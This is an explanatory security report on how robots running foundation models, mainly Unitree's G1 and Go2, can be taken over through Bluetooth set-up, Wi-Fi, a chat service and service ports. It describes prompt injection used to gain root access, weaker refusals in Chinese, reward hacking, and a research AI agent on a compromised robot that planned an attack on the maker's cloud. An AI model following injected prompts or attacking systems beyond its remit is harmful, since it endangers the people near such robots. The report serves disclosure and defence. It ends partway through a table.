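# Bluetooth, NFC, service-port and fallback weaknesses in robots that run foundation models

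## How these robots are built and who can get close to them

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Companies and laboratories now put such models into humanoids, four-legged robots and cars to talk with people, plan errands or move limbs. These machines also come with ordinary Bluetooth and Wi-Fi radios, key-card readers, USB and diagnostic sockets, and hand-held controllers. A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an outsider can send it input or touch it.

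A robot's attack surface moves among people. In *SoK*, a review of 89 studies of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because anyone in a hospital, factory or public venue can approach one. They noted in August 2025 that nobody had publicly documented a major cyberattack on a humanoid. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who opened up or broke into robots in their own laboratories.

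The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, is a good example because its maker, a distributor, several users and a security researcher have all described how it is built. It stands 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. Unitree sells it with 23 to 43 powered joints, a depth camera, a laser scanner, four microphones and a speaker. The developer version has two computers. One runs Unitree's own motion program and is closed to customers, and the other, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, runs software the customer writes.

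### From a spoken request to a moving hand

A robot that runs a foundation model has five layers. The top layer is the model itself, which can be a language model that interprets speech and plans, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, or both. The second layer is the computer that hosts the model. The third is a motion controller, which keeps the robot upright and converts a command such as "walk forward" into a target for every joint. The fourth is motor firmware, the software stored in the joint electronics, which converts those targets into electric current. The bottom layer should be a safety circuit, separate wiring that stops the robot regardless of what the software is doing.

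Suppose someone in an office tells a Unitree G1 humanoid, "bring me the cup". The robot's microphones pick up the sentence, and a voice program on the robot passes it on. Since firmware version 1.3.0, Unitree has connected the robot to what it calls a GPT model, which handles spoken chat, actions and music when the robot is online, so the words leave the building. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a teardown of the G1, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), a researcher at the firm Alias Robotics, recorded the robot's chat program holding a connection to an outside server.

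The host can also be local. The Chinese company UBTECH publishes two versions of a speech program for its Walker TienKung humanoid. One, described in *Online voice interaction*, relies on cloud speech services and an online language model. The other, described in *Project Overview*, works fully offline, but so far only in Chinese. Unitree offers a backpack computer for the G1, with 128 gigabytes of memory, to run large models on the robot itself.

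Fetching a cup takes more than conversation, so developers add their own planning software. VectorRobotics, a student team at Carnegie Mellon University, gives its G1 a library of eight basic skills, including going to a place, finding an object from a description and moving an arm to a point. VectorRobotics' *System Interface* (2026) also lists five skills built from these, one for going to a named place and four for riding a lift. A planning program chooses skills and puts them in sequence. The team put the language and vision models on one onboard computer, object tracking on another, and arm control and navigation on a third. It did this partly to keep the heavy models away from the control loop and partly to stop depending on outside Wi-Fi.

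The team's list contains no skill for grasping, which a VLA would handle. Hugging Face's *Unitree G1*, a page in the documentation of the open-source robot-learning library LeRobot, shows how to record a person performing a task through the robot, train a VLA on the recordings, and run it with a written task description. In the example, the VLA issues movements 30 times a second while a separate learned controller controls the legs. The control software can run on the robot or on a laptop connected by Ethernet cable or, experimentally, by Wi-Fi. Developers can thus control a G1's whole body from a computer several metres away, using access that Unitree provides for this purpose.

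Balance control runs much faster. Surve and colleagues write that the data-processing layer, which holds the real-time control loops, typically completes a cycle every 1 to 10 milliseconds. VectorRobotics' software receives joint readings about 500 times a second, or about 17 for each step of a VLA running at 30 steps a second. A language model that needs a second or more to answer is too slow for that loop, so designers have it set goals and leave simpler programs to carry them out. Sabouri (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on a staircase and fall.

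The motion program sends its targets over DDS, a messaging system in which programs publish data to topics that other programs subscribe to. According to Unitree, one topic controls all the body's joint motors, and each dexterous hand has its own topic. DDS can check who is publishing, but Surve and colleagues found that default settings in robot middleware often favour ease of use over such checks.

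These robots have weaker safeguards than a factory robot, where pressing a red button physically cuts the power. The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, describes the emergency stop as a combination of buttons on the hand-held controller that damps the joints, so the robot sinks slowly to the ground. This kind of stop needs a working radio link and working software on the robot, so it offers little protection against someone who controls that software. The battery has its own power switch, but a person has to stand next to the robot to press it, and a humanoid that loses power while standing falls over.

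### Ways in from nearby

Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) is a low-power radio standard with an ordinary range of some tens of metres. Many robots use it for *provisioning*, the set-up step in which a phone sends a new device its Wi-Fi details and assigns it an owner. A new robot has no screen or keyboard and does not yet have the Wi-Fi password, so it needs another link before it can join the network. Pairing, in which two devices agree on keys for later contact, often happens in the same step. Makers usually expect the phone to be close. For example, Agora, which sells a kit for voice assistants, asks users in *Configure device network* to stay within 5 metres. This is advice for getting a reliable connection, and it does not prevent someone with a better antenna from connecting from farther away.

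Unitree's phone app connects to the G1 over BLE, mainly for network configuration and "security verification". A G1 user who publishes notes as zeulewan explains in *Unitree Explore App* that the Bluetooth radio belongs to the motion computer, which Unitree keeps closed. Mayoral-Vilches's teardown is consistent with this, as it shows a shielded Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module on the same board as that computer's main chip. A stranger's phone would therefore connect to the same computer that runs the robot's balance program, and the owner cannot easily inspect or repair that computer's software. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated resulting weaknesses in Unitree robots, including a *wormable* flaw, which lets a compromised robot infect the next without human help.

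Robots with a short-range radio link often rely on a cloud account too. Unitree's phone app contacts the company's server to bind a robot to a user. The server also helps the phone and robot find each other for video and control, relays their data when a direct connection fails, and delivers software updates. This lets an owner reach the robot from another building and keep ownership after losing a phone. But it makes the security of the local link and the account depend on each other, because someone who takes over the set-up step may become the registered owner, and someone who steals the account may not need to come near the robot. The app can also recalibrate joints and fine-tune their angles.

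How much data the G1 sends to the cloud is disputed. Unitree says the robot connects to its cloud only after the user authorises it. Mayoral-Vilches monitored a G1's network traffic and found persistent connections sending the robot's state and sensor data to outside servers without explicit consent. For the robot and software examined, the observed traffic is stronger evidence than Unitree's description.

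After set-up, Wi-Fi carries most of the traffic: video, laser scans, motion status and control commands. The robot can join the building's network, or the phone can join the robot's own hotspot, in which case Unitree (2024) advises keeping the two close together. Wi-Fi passes through walls and covers a floor or more of a building, so a person on the same network may be far from the robot. The division between the robot's open and closed computers does not necessarily stop that person. In zeulewan's notes, a tablet that joined a hotspot on the developer computer could reach the motion computer and make the robot walk.

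The G1's hand-held controller has two radios, one for Bluetooth and one for a separate data link. MYBOTSHOP gives its range as more than 100 metres in the open, the longest stated range of the G1's local links. The owner binds the controller to the robot through the app, and it sends both the joystick commands and the emergency stop.

Near-field communication (NFC) works over a few centimetres, so banks and car makers use it in payment cards and key cards, where holding the card to the reader is supposed to prove that its owner is there. Unitree's specification for the G1 humanoid lists no NFC reader. This report covers NFC mainly because cars can use it to control who unlocks the doors.

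A *maintenance port* is a physical connector meant for service or development, such as USB, a serial line or a car's diagnostic socket. The G1 developer version has many on the outside, and Unitree lists two Ethernet sockets, four USB-C sockets, pins for serial connections, and Ethernet debugging interfaces for both computers. A research robot would be of little use to a laboratory without such ports. Mayoral-Vilches found the main board behind the chest plate, with many plug-in connectors where someone could attach foreign hardware.

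### What an attacker gains, and how specialists score it

*Root access* is full administrative control of a computer, which lets someone read every file, replace any program and delete the traces. From here on, a *takeover* means that an attacker gains root access to the computers that run the robot, or the ability to rewrite their software. A takeover can be partial if the robot has several computers. For example, root access to the G1's developer computer does not by itself give root access to its motion computer, although the developer computer can already send joint commands, as Unitree intended.

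*Firmware* is the software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware. An attacker who changes it may keep access after a restart, and even after all the software that runs on top of it is reinstalled. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers loaded modified firmware onto an industrial robot's hand-held operator panel, which accepted unsigned firmware. The panel then showed the operator false information about what the robot was doing.

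The usual defense is *secure boot*, a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed by its maker. Each stage of the start-up verifies the signature on the next before handing over control, so a gap early in the chain undermines every later check. Mayoral-Vilches reports such gaps for the Rockchip processor in the G1, and says there is little public documentation of how its secure boot works. These findings concern the chip's platform. The report's claims about the robot itself are more cautious, describing only what someone with physical access "could potentially" do.

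Researchers who find a flaw of this sort usually seek a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities that the American non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. Each entry gives the flaw a number so that researchers, manufacturers and users can be sure they mean the same one. A product may have no entries because it is secure or because nobody has looked for flaws in it.

Many entries carry a severity score from 0 to 10. By convention 7.0 and above counts as high and 9.0 and above as critical. The rules come from a non-profit association of security response teams, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) is the current version. Scorers ask how hard the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account beforehand, whether a victim has to do something, and how much damage follows. They also have to place the attacker in one of four positions:

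- *Network*: the attack works from one or more network hops away, up to the whole internet.
- *Adjacent*: the attacker has to share a radio neighbourhood, such as Bluetooth, NFC or Wi-Fi range, or the same local network.
- *Local*: the attacker acts through the system itself, at its keyboard or through a login session, or tricks a user into opening a harmful file.
- *Physical*: the attacker has to touch or manipulate the device.

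All else being equal, the score falls from the first position to the last. FIRST reasons that more people can attack a device from afar than can physically reach it. This is plainly right for a server in a locked room, but it fits a humanoid in a shopping centre less well, since hundreds of strangers a day may pass within Bluetooth range. FIRST expects the user of a product to account for such circumstances in a separate group of "environmental" values, which the published score normally lacks. The adjacent class is also broad, covering both a card reader that works at three centimetres and a company network that spans several floors.

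Professionals can disagree about how close an attacker must be to exploit a flaw. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zephyr Project as of 03/04/2025* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists two scores for one flaw in an operating system for small devices. One scorer entered "physical", while the other entered "adjacent" because an attacker could reach the flaw by radio or over a local network. It is therefore worth checking which attacker position a published score for a robot's Bluetooth flaw assumes.

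The scoring system can account for bodily harm. Scorers rate the effect on the vulnerable software separately from the effect on whatever depends on it, and FIRST includes human safety in the second rating. A G1 at its top speed of 2 metres a second carries about 70 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a third of the 225 joules that Sabouri calculates for a 50-kilogram robot dog at 3 metres a second. Sabouri considers 225 joules enough to injure someone severely.

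### Four kinds of attacker

What a person can try depends mostly on access, and four cases cover most of what happens near a robot.

| Attacker | What this person can reach | Usual position in the score |
|---|---|---|
| A passer-by | Bluetooth, the robot's own hotspot, the controller's radio link; NFC only within centimetres | Adjacent |
| A guest on the Wi-Fi | Every service the robot offers to other devices on the network, possibly from another floor | Adjacent |
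| Someone alone with the robot for minutes | The outer USB and Ethernet sockets, the battery and its switch | Physical |
| A technician | The opened chest, the main board, service logins and update tools | Physical or local |

A passer-by has little time and no password, so they can exploit only a flaw that works quickly and without a password. A hotel guest or office visitor has hours, and a credential that the host gave them freely. Cleaners, night staff and trade-fair visitors could realistically get minutes alone with the robot. Technicians are hard to defend against because their work requires the same access an attacker would want, and an owner can hardly tell a repair from tampering by looking.

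A buyer who can work on a robot at home with no time limit should be considered alongside the technician. Mayoral-Vilches worked in this position and extracted the complete file system from a G1. Two layers of encryption protect the robot's configuration files. One uses the same key on every G1, and breaking it took a fraction of a second. The other depends on the individual robot's hardware, and the attempt to break it failed. Work on a single robot can therefore expose part of the protection on every robot of the same model.

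### Where alignment sits

*Alignment* here means the training and instructions that make a model pursue what its makers and users intend and refuse harmful requests. If someone tells the G1 to throw the cup at a colleague, an aligned language model should decline, so the planning program receives nothing to carry out. This protection is in the top layer, in the model's numerical weights and the standing instructions developers give it.

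The LeRobot recipe trains a vision-language-action model (VLA) to imitate recorded movements and has no step that teaches it to refuse a task. In a robot that pairs a language model with such a VLA, the language model may be the only part that refuses tasks, and a program that sends tasks directly to the VLA would bypass the language model.

Surve and colleagues sort humanoid security into their own seven-layer scheme, in which alignment would fall under "decision-making". That layer contains 11 of the 39 attacks they collected. One is reward hacking, a familiar alignment problem in which a system earns its training reward in a way its designers did not intend. Others in that layer, such as malicious updates and altered control settings, never involve the model's judgement. The remaining 28 attacks target sensors, timing, messaging, hardware, application software and the channels through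 which people address the robot. The count shows how much of the machine lies outside the part that alignment shapes, though it does not measure how likely each attack is.

The language model also depends on the layers below it. It gets its camera images through other programs and relies on software it does not control to turn its plans into joint movements. Surve and colleagues describe how an overwrite through a hardware debug connector could distort the robot's estimate of its own position, and therefore its higher-level decisions. The motion controller does not need the language model, so an operator can walk a G1 across a room with the hand-held controller while no model is running.

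## Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have twice published ways for someone within Bluetooth range to gain root access to a Unitree humanoid. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre released UniPwn, which works on at least four of the company's models, on 20 September 2025. Olivier Laflamme described a takeover of the G1 EDU, the developer version of the G1, on 27 August 2026. Both attacks begin at the link used to set up the robot from a phone. Between the two disclosures, Unitree changed the design of that link and how it dealt with researchers.

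### UniPwn

UniPwn is an exploit, a working demonstration that someone can use a flaw, and it affects Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The robots share the flaw because Unitree reuses its software. According to the US vulnerability database, NVD (2025), the firmware of all Unitree models derives from one codebase, MIT Cheetah, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2.

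The flaw was in how the robots were set up over Bluetooth Low Energy. The phone and the robot encrypted their set-up messages, but Unitree had built the same key into every robot, so anyone who extracted it from one robot had the key for all of them. Makris had posted the key on X in July 2025, two months before the full disclosure.

The shared key also undermined the robot's authentication. Unitree intended the robot to accept set-up data only from authenticated users, but every robot accepted the same fixed answer as proof. AHA!, a hacker group in Austin, Texas, concludes in its advisory *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that anyone connecting with the key faced no real authentication.

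This access allowed a takeover because the robot passed the Wi-Fi name and password, unfiltered, to a script running with root privileges, which could run part of the text as a command. This kind of flaw is called command injection. A safer program treats anything entered in a password field as plain text.

Fixing any one of these faults would have helped, though not equally. AHA! points out that proper authentication would have kept strangers out, but any legitimate user could still have gained root access, which nobody needs to set up the robot from a phone. Filtering the text would have stopped the commands, but a stranger could still have changed the robot's network settings. AHA! also found the filtering mistake in two scripts, so fixing only one would leave the other vulnerable.

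The attacker gains root access to the closed motion computer. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could install a hidden program that starts with the robot, sends out data and blocks new firmware without the owner noticing. Blocking updates would be especially damaging because manufacturers normally use them to repair robots they have already sold.

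### How one robot could infect the next

The researchers called the flaw wormable and warned of "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". A botnet is a group of machines under one attacker's control. A compromised robot has a Bluetooth radio, a computer and the key that all the robots share, so it can pass the next robot's check without guessing a password or tricking an owner.

Unlike a laptop or a light bulb, a compromised robot can walk to its next target. AHA! describes an attacker who takes over one robot in the field, for example at a siege, and walks it back among others of its kind. The group calls the combination of flaws "extremely viral".

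This conclusion came from the design of the flaw, and Makris and Finisterre reported no outbreak. How far an infection would spread depends on circumstances they could not measure. A household with one Go2 has no second robot within range, while a laboratory, rental fleet or trade fair may have a dozen. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly notes that real-world spread depends on how owners configure, patch and operate their machines. AHA! classed the known exploitation as proof of concept only and rated the technical impact as total.

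### Four entries in the catalogue

The faults received four CVE entries. CVE-2025-35027 and CVE-2025-60017 cover the two scripts that could run text as commands. CVE-2025-60250 covers the shared key, and CVE-2025-60251 covers the fixed answer. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, their severity scores range from 4.7 to 8.2, so none is critical.

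These scores understate the danger, because each entry describes one fault and an attacker uses several together. CVE-2025-35027 is scored 7.3 partly because its scorer assumed the attacker already has some privileges on the robot. AHA! itself calls this "somewhat misleading", since the shared key gives anyone those privileges. The scorer also entered no loss of availability, although the published demonstration restarts the robot and root access would let an attacker permanently disable it. With "no privileges" and full loss of availability, the same formula gives 8.8. BeyondMachines advised owners to take the flaws more seriously than the scores suggest, because police and military use makes these robots valuable targets.

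### Unitree's response in 2025

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, by email and through a public message in one of the company's code repositories. Unitree set up an address for security reports only after two weeks of talks, according to BeyondMachines. On 20 July it told the researchers that a fix might take years. It stopped answering them the same month, and they then decided to publish.

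Makris already distrusted Unitree. Earlier in 2025, he and a colleague had reported an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1, an older robot dog (CVE-2025-2894). *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (Axios, 2025) reported that the two were unsure whether Unitree had intended to enable surveillance or had programmed carelessly. John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House committee on China, called it intentional. The evidence on UniPwn does not show whether its flaws were intentional either. Unfiltered text and built-in keys are common errors in cheap connected devices, and a company that wanted secret access would have little need for a method that works only from nearby and that any owner can discover.

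On 29 September 2025, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would distribute them soon. AHA! checked the company's recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not repair the command injection. Unitree may have finished repairs that it had not yet shipped, but the available updates left robots vulnerable to a working exploit that was public.

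Publishing under those conditions gave attackers a finished method while owners had no patch. Waiting would have left owners uninformed for what Unitree itself had said could be years, with the key already on X. Owners who read the warning could at least take precautions. Mayoral-Vilches, the Alias Robotics researcher who took apart a G1, suggested connecting the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and turning Bluetooth off. But he also said, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real". Ordinary customers have little control over the closed computer that runs the radio.

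Makris was particularly worried about a trial of the Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun. BeyondMachines reports that the trial covered armed sieges. Makris said he had tried to warn the force before publication and that it had ignored him.

### What Alias Robotics found in the G1

Mayoral-Vilches published his teardown of the G1 on 19 September 2025, the day before UniPwn appeared. He then wrote a shorter brief with UniPwn's discoverers. That brief, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), adds another humanoid, the R1, to the list of models that share the key. The two papers contain a finding about data collection that newspapers repeated widely and a favourable grade for the robot's security, both of which need some explanation.

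For ten minutes on 9 September, the team intercepted the G1's messages before the robot encrypted them. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a Unitree server its battery charge and temperature, joint positions and temperatures, orientation, list of running services and processor load. A manufacturer could use such data for maintenance, but the team found no notice of the collection and no way to opt out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that this may violate European data-protection law.

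The evidence that the robot also sends out sound and pictures is weaker. The abstract of the teardown includes "audio, visual, spatial" data in what the robot transmits. The brief lists microphones, cameras and laser scans as channels that the team saw inside the robot, but says that its limited inspection could not confirm that their data leaves the robot. The amount of traffic supports the brief's more cautious account. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second, which is far too little for video. Both papers give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, which would have come to about 77 megabytes over the same period. That figure may be a momentary connection speed, but it cannot be the average. The capture shows regular reports about the robot's condition, but does not establish whether Unitree can also listen and watch.

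Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1 an overall security rating of "B+" and called its weaknesses minor, even though the robot has a Bluetooth flaw that gives any passer-by root access and that the brief calls critical. The rating closes a chapter on how the robot starts and supervises its services and how it encrypts its configuration files. Mayoral-Vilches deliberately withheld how he first gained access, and examined what he found afterwards. Buyers should therefore read the rating as a judgement of the robot's internal protections, not of how hard the robot is to break into.

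Some of those protections are good. For example, the robot generates new passwords every time it starts, so a password copied from one session won't work in the next. But the grade is higher than the reported findings justify. A table in the chapter credits the G1 with "No Hardcoded Secrets", although the text a few pages earlier describes an encryption key that is identical on all G1 robots. The brief reprints the table after reporting another shared key, the one for Bluetooth. The teardown also found that the robot's version of ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, had been out of support since May 2023.

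The team also tested how a compromised G1 could be used against other systems. They installed an AI security agent on the robot and let it look for weaknesses in Unitree's cloud. The agent mapped the connections, found poorly protected credentials on the robot and planned an attack. The experiment stopped at preparation because the server rejected the agent's anonymous login and the researchers did not let it use the credentials. The agent also started with access that the researchers had given it. The experiment therefore supports only the limited conclusion that a robot under someone else's control can serve as a base inside any network its owner has connected it to.

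### The chat service as a way into the G1 EDU

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 EDU before publishing two routes to root access on its motion computer. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes them as independent. CVE-2026-76639 runs through a service named chat_go, and CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth. Both affect firmware up to version 1.5.2.

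chat_go is probably the part of the G1's voice assistant that handles conversation and connects the robot to its language model. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, calls it the robot's AI chatbot service. The Alias Robotics teardown lists it under voice and chat functions, next to a separate program that captures sound from the microphones. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues believe that conversation transcripts pass through it to an outside server. chat_go may have other functions, since the brief also mentions it in connection with control from a phone app.

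The service accepts "knowledge" files for the chatbot but did not properly check their names. An attacker could use this error, called path traversal, to place a file outside the intended folder, where another part of the robot would run it with root rights. The official record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), lists two other weaknesses that the attack needs: a link from the network into the robot's internal messaging that requires no login, and a fixed key that any program on the robot can read.

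For this route, the attacker has to connect by Ethernet cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi hotspot, as Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*. The route does not work over Bluetooth. Of the four kinds of attacker described earlier, those who could use it are a person alone with the robot for a few minutes and somebody who has connected to its hotspot.

This attack does not involve the language model. A model that refuses every harmful request would not have prevented it, because the mistake is in the ordinary program that stores files for the model. Another team, Qu, Xu and Xiao, did attack through the model. At a hacker congress in December 2025, they reported in *Skynet Starter Kit* that they had gained root access to Unitree robots by prompt injection, which means feeding a language model text that it mistakes for instructions. They also found flaws in the robots'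 Bluetooth, a second radio link and the cloud services. A chatbot can thus expose a robot to attack both through prompts that manipulate the model and through flaws in the software around it.

### The Bluetooth route and the missing ownership check

The Bluetooth route has more in common with UniPwn, but Unitree had made it considerably harder to exploit. The G1 EDU still answered a first contact from any nearby device without pairing, and it replied with its own key in encrypted form. Sending the key was not a mistake in itself, since only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it.

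The cloud, however, would provide the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, which is free, without checking whether that account owned the robot. An outsider could therefore use the key to somebody else's G1 EDU to pass as an authenticated user, then gain root access through a buffer overflow in the Wi-Fi set-up program. This type of error, known for decades, occurs when a program writes more data into memory than it has set aside room for and overwrites whatever lies next to it.

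INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing no pairing and no credentials. That is right for the robot's side of the exchange, but Laflamme's attack on a robot registered to another owner also needed a cloud account. Anybody can open an account, so this requirement adds little difficulty. It matters much more for the repair, because the step passes through Unitree's servers, where Unitree can block it.

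The Bluetooth demonstration also depended on the chat_go flaw, although that flaw can be exploited on its own. Modern operating systems place programs at random positions in memory to make attacks of this kind harder, and Laflamme used the chat_go flaw to find where the Bluetooth program was.

Scorers accordingly rated the Bluetooth route as less severe. On the older version of the scale, *CVE-2026-76640*, from the Croatian computer emergency team CERT.hr, gives it 7.5, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639* gives the chat_go route 8.8. On the current version, the scores are 7.7 and 8.7. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* scores the Bluetooth route 7.7 because it rates the attack as complex and lists no effect on anything beyond the vulnerable software. The second choice is hard to defend for a walking machine, because the scale counts human safety among those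 wider effects. Laflamme, quoted by Paganini, warns that an intruder could switch off the robot's collision detection and other safety checks. He also mentions spying through the cameras and microphones, and replacing the robot's image-recognition models with tampered ones.

### What Laflamme tested and what Unitree repaired

Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread, so his evidence is more direct than the warning about UniPwn. He used two G1 robots in one room, and the attack passed from one to the other. A test this small could not show how quickly an infection would move through a warehouse, or whether the attack would still work at the edge of Bluetooth range or among robots with different firmware.

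UniPwn exploited a key shared by all robots, so a compromised robot could attack its neighbours without outside help. In the 2026 design each robot had its own key, so a spreading infection would have had to send a request to Unitree's cloud for each new victim. Unitree could have stopped the spread centrally if somebody had noticed the requests.

Unitree repaired the cloud flaw first. Laflamme discovered it in May 2026, and his timeline places the new ownership check between 1 July and 6 August. The Hacker News dates the check to July. It breaks the attack chain as he had demonstrated it, and it protected every G1 EDU at once, including those whose owners never install updates. It does not revoke keys that someone had already obtained. The remaining cloud-assisted route requires either such a key or an account to which the target robot is registered.

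The faults inside the robot took longer to fix. When Laflamme published on 27 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them. The latest account, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), from 4 December, says Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack chain. Its source for the release is Laflamme, who says he has not checked the fix himself. Owners should install the update, but no independent party has publicly confirmed that it works. It is also unconfirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws.

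| | UniPwn, 2025 | G1 EDU over Bluetooth, 2026 | G1 EDU through chat_go, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Go2, B2, G1, H1; the brief adds R1 | G1 EDU; others unconfirmed | G1 EDU; others unconfirmed |
| Attacker's position | Bluetooth range | Bluetooth range, with a Unitree account | Ethernet cable or the robot's hotspot |
| Failure of secrecy | One key for all robots | Cloud released any robot's key to any account | Fixed key readable by every program on the robot |
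| Error that gave root access | Unfiltered Wi-Fi name or password | Buffer overflow | Unchecked file name |
| Score, older scale | 4.7 to 8.2 over four entries | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Evidence of spread | Inferred from the design | Two robots in one room | None reported |
| Repair | Missing from updates checked on 7 October 2025 | Cloud check in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 not verified | No separately confirmed repair |

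### What Unitree had improved

The clearest technical improvement is the separate key for each robot. In 2025, extracting a key from one robot exposed the whole fleet. By 2026, an attacker needed a different key for every robot, and Unitree kept the means of decrypting those keys off the robots. This design was sound, but it failed because the server did not check ownership. Central control also concentrates risk, since one faulty server check exposed every G1 EDU within an attacker's reach, just as the shared key had.

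Unitree had made less progress with the set-up text. According to INCIBE, the Wi-Fi script still inserted the caller's text without sanitizing it. Paganini explains that this let an attacker change the robot's network configuration and make it join a hotspot of the attacker's choosing. UniPwn had used the same kind of flaw to get root access directly, whereas Laflamme needed a separate and much more difficult memory attack to get it.

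The older form of the flaw also seems to have persisted on some robots. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported in May 2026, eight months after UniPwn, that the video maker Benn Jordan had run his own commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password. This is only one robot, so it is little evidence of how common the flaw still was across the fleet.

Unitree's treatment of researchers changed the most. Makris and Finisterre had talked with the company for two months without result, whereas Laflamme called his experience close to ideal. Unitree verified his findings quickly, fixed its cloud within about two months of his report, and on 6 August paid him $5,000, of which $4,000 was for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for chat_go. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. put the total at $6,700. The difference may be partly due to the flaws themselves, since a company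 can fix its own server far more easily than the firmware of robots that customers already have. Even so, a researcher who reported a serious flaw in 2026 had a reason to wait for the repair before publishing.

### Later Unitree flaws in the official records

Other entries from 2026, three of them from February, show that the Bluetooth link was one weak point among several. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) concerns missing authentication in the Go2's internal messaging, which lets somebody on the same network plant code that runs as root and survives a restart. The entry refers to a write-up on Laflamme's website, so he had been working on Unitree's robots for some time before the G1 disclosure. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27510* describes how an attacker who can access the storage on the owner's phone can get root access to the robot, because the Go2 runs programs that users create in the Android app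 without checking whether anyone has altered them.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the February entry with the widest reach, reports that an attacker can recover the key material that protects Unitree's firmware update files and alter their contents. The problem appears to affect everything the company was selling on 26 February 2026. The record adds that nobody had publicly documented a way to get altered firmware into the update process at that time. If somebody finds one, it would undermine the process Unitree uses to fix all its other flaws.

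The most recent entry, from 24 October, is OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), a copy of the official record. It describes another command injection in the Go2, in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with a critical severity score of 9.4. The scorer judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account if a user does something ordinary at the right moment. Unlike VulnCheck, the scorer also counted severe effects on systems beyond the vulnerable software. OffSeq knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Automatically generated advice on the page recommends version 1.1.11.5, but the record lists no repaired version.

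Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain, so its long list of reported flaws does not mean that its robots are worse than those of its competitors. Paganini puts the price of the G1 at $20,000, which a laboratory or a determined individual can afford, while few outsiders can buy a humanoid from the American companies that still keep theirs in pilot projects. The low price also puts Unitree's robots into more homes, universities and police forces, so their flaws can affect more people.

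## An audit of the Unitree Go2, from Bluetooth to the USB port

Most researchers who broke into Unitree robots used one or two routes. A team from Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong looked for weaknesses across a single product, the Go2 robot dog, including its radios, phone app, cloud service, language model and physical ports. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, December 2025), the team reported ten flaws, which it calls the "Ten Sins of Embodied AI Security" (embodied AI is AI that has a body).

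Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, lists the Go2 at about 15 kilograms, with prices starting at $1,600. It also advertises a "GPT" feature without naming the model. Huang and colleagues chose the robot because it is cheap, common and open enough to study. They thought research on robot safety had focused too much on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules.

### How the team examined the robot

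The team divided the Go2 into three layers. "Sensors and control modules" covers the parts that take in signals or move the robot, including Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, cameras and motors. "Core components" covers the phone app, the main computers and Unitree's cloud, and "external expansion interfaces" covers USB and other sockets. The team recorded radio traffic, took the app apart to read its code, sent altered requests to the cloud and connected equipment to the ports.

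The app was the auditors' most productive source. Its code helped reveal each of the first four flaws, and an attacker can study it without buying a robot. The audit plan also included physical tests of the cameras, laser scanner and motor control, but the paper gives no results for them, and none of the ten flaws concerns those parts. The paper therefore doesn't show how well the sensors and motors withstand attack.

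| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Fix that the paper proposes or implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One set-up key for all robots | Bluetooth range | A separate key for each robot, rooted in its hardware |
| 2. Predictable proof of identity | Bluetooth range | A fresh challenge at every connection |
| 3. Exposed Wi-Fi password | Bluetooth range during set-up | Temporary keys for each session |
| 4. Missing certificate check in the app | Control of the phone's network connection | Strict certificate checks |
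| 5. Default login | The same local network | A forced password change at first login |
| 6. Weaker refusals in Chinese | A conversation with the robot | Equal safeguards in all languages; speech kept apart from movement |
| 7. Open command relay in the app | A malicious app on the owner's phone | Removal of the relay, or a check on who is calling |
| 8. Weak rules for claiming a robot | Bluetooth range of an unclaimed robot | Cryptographic proof of ownership |
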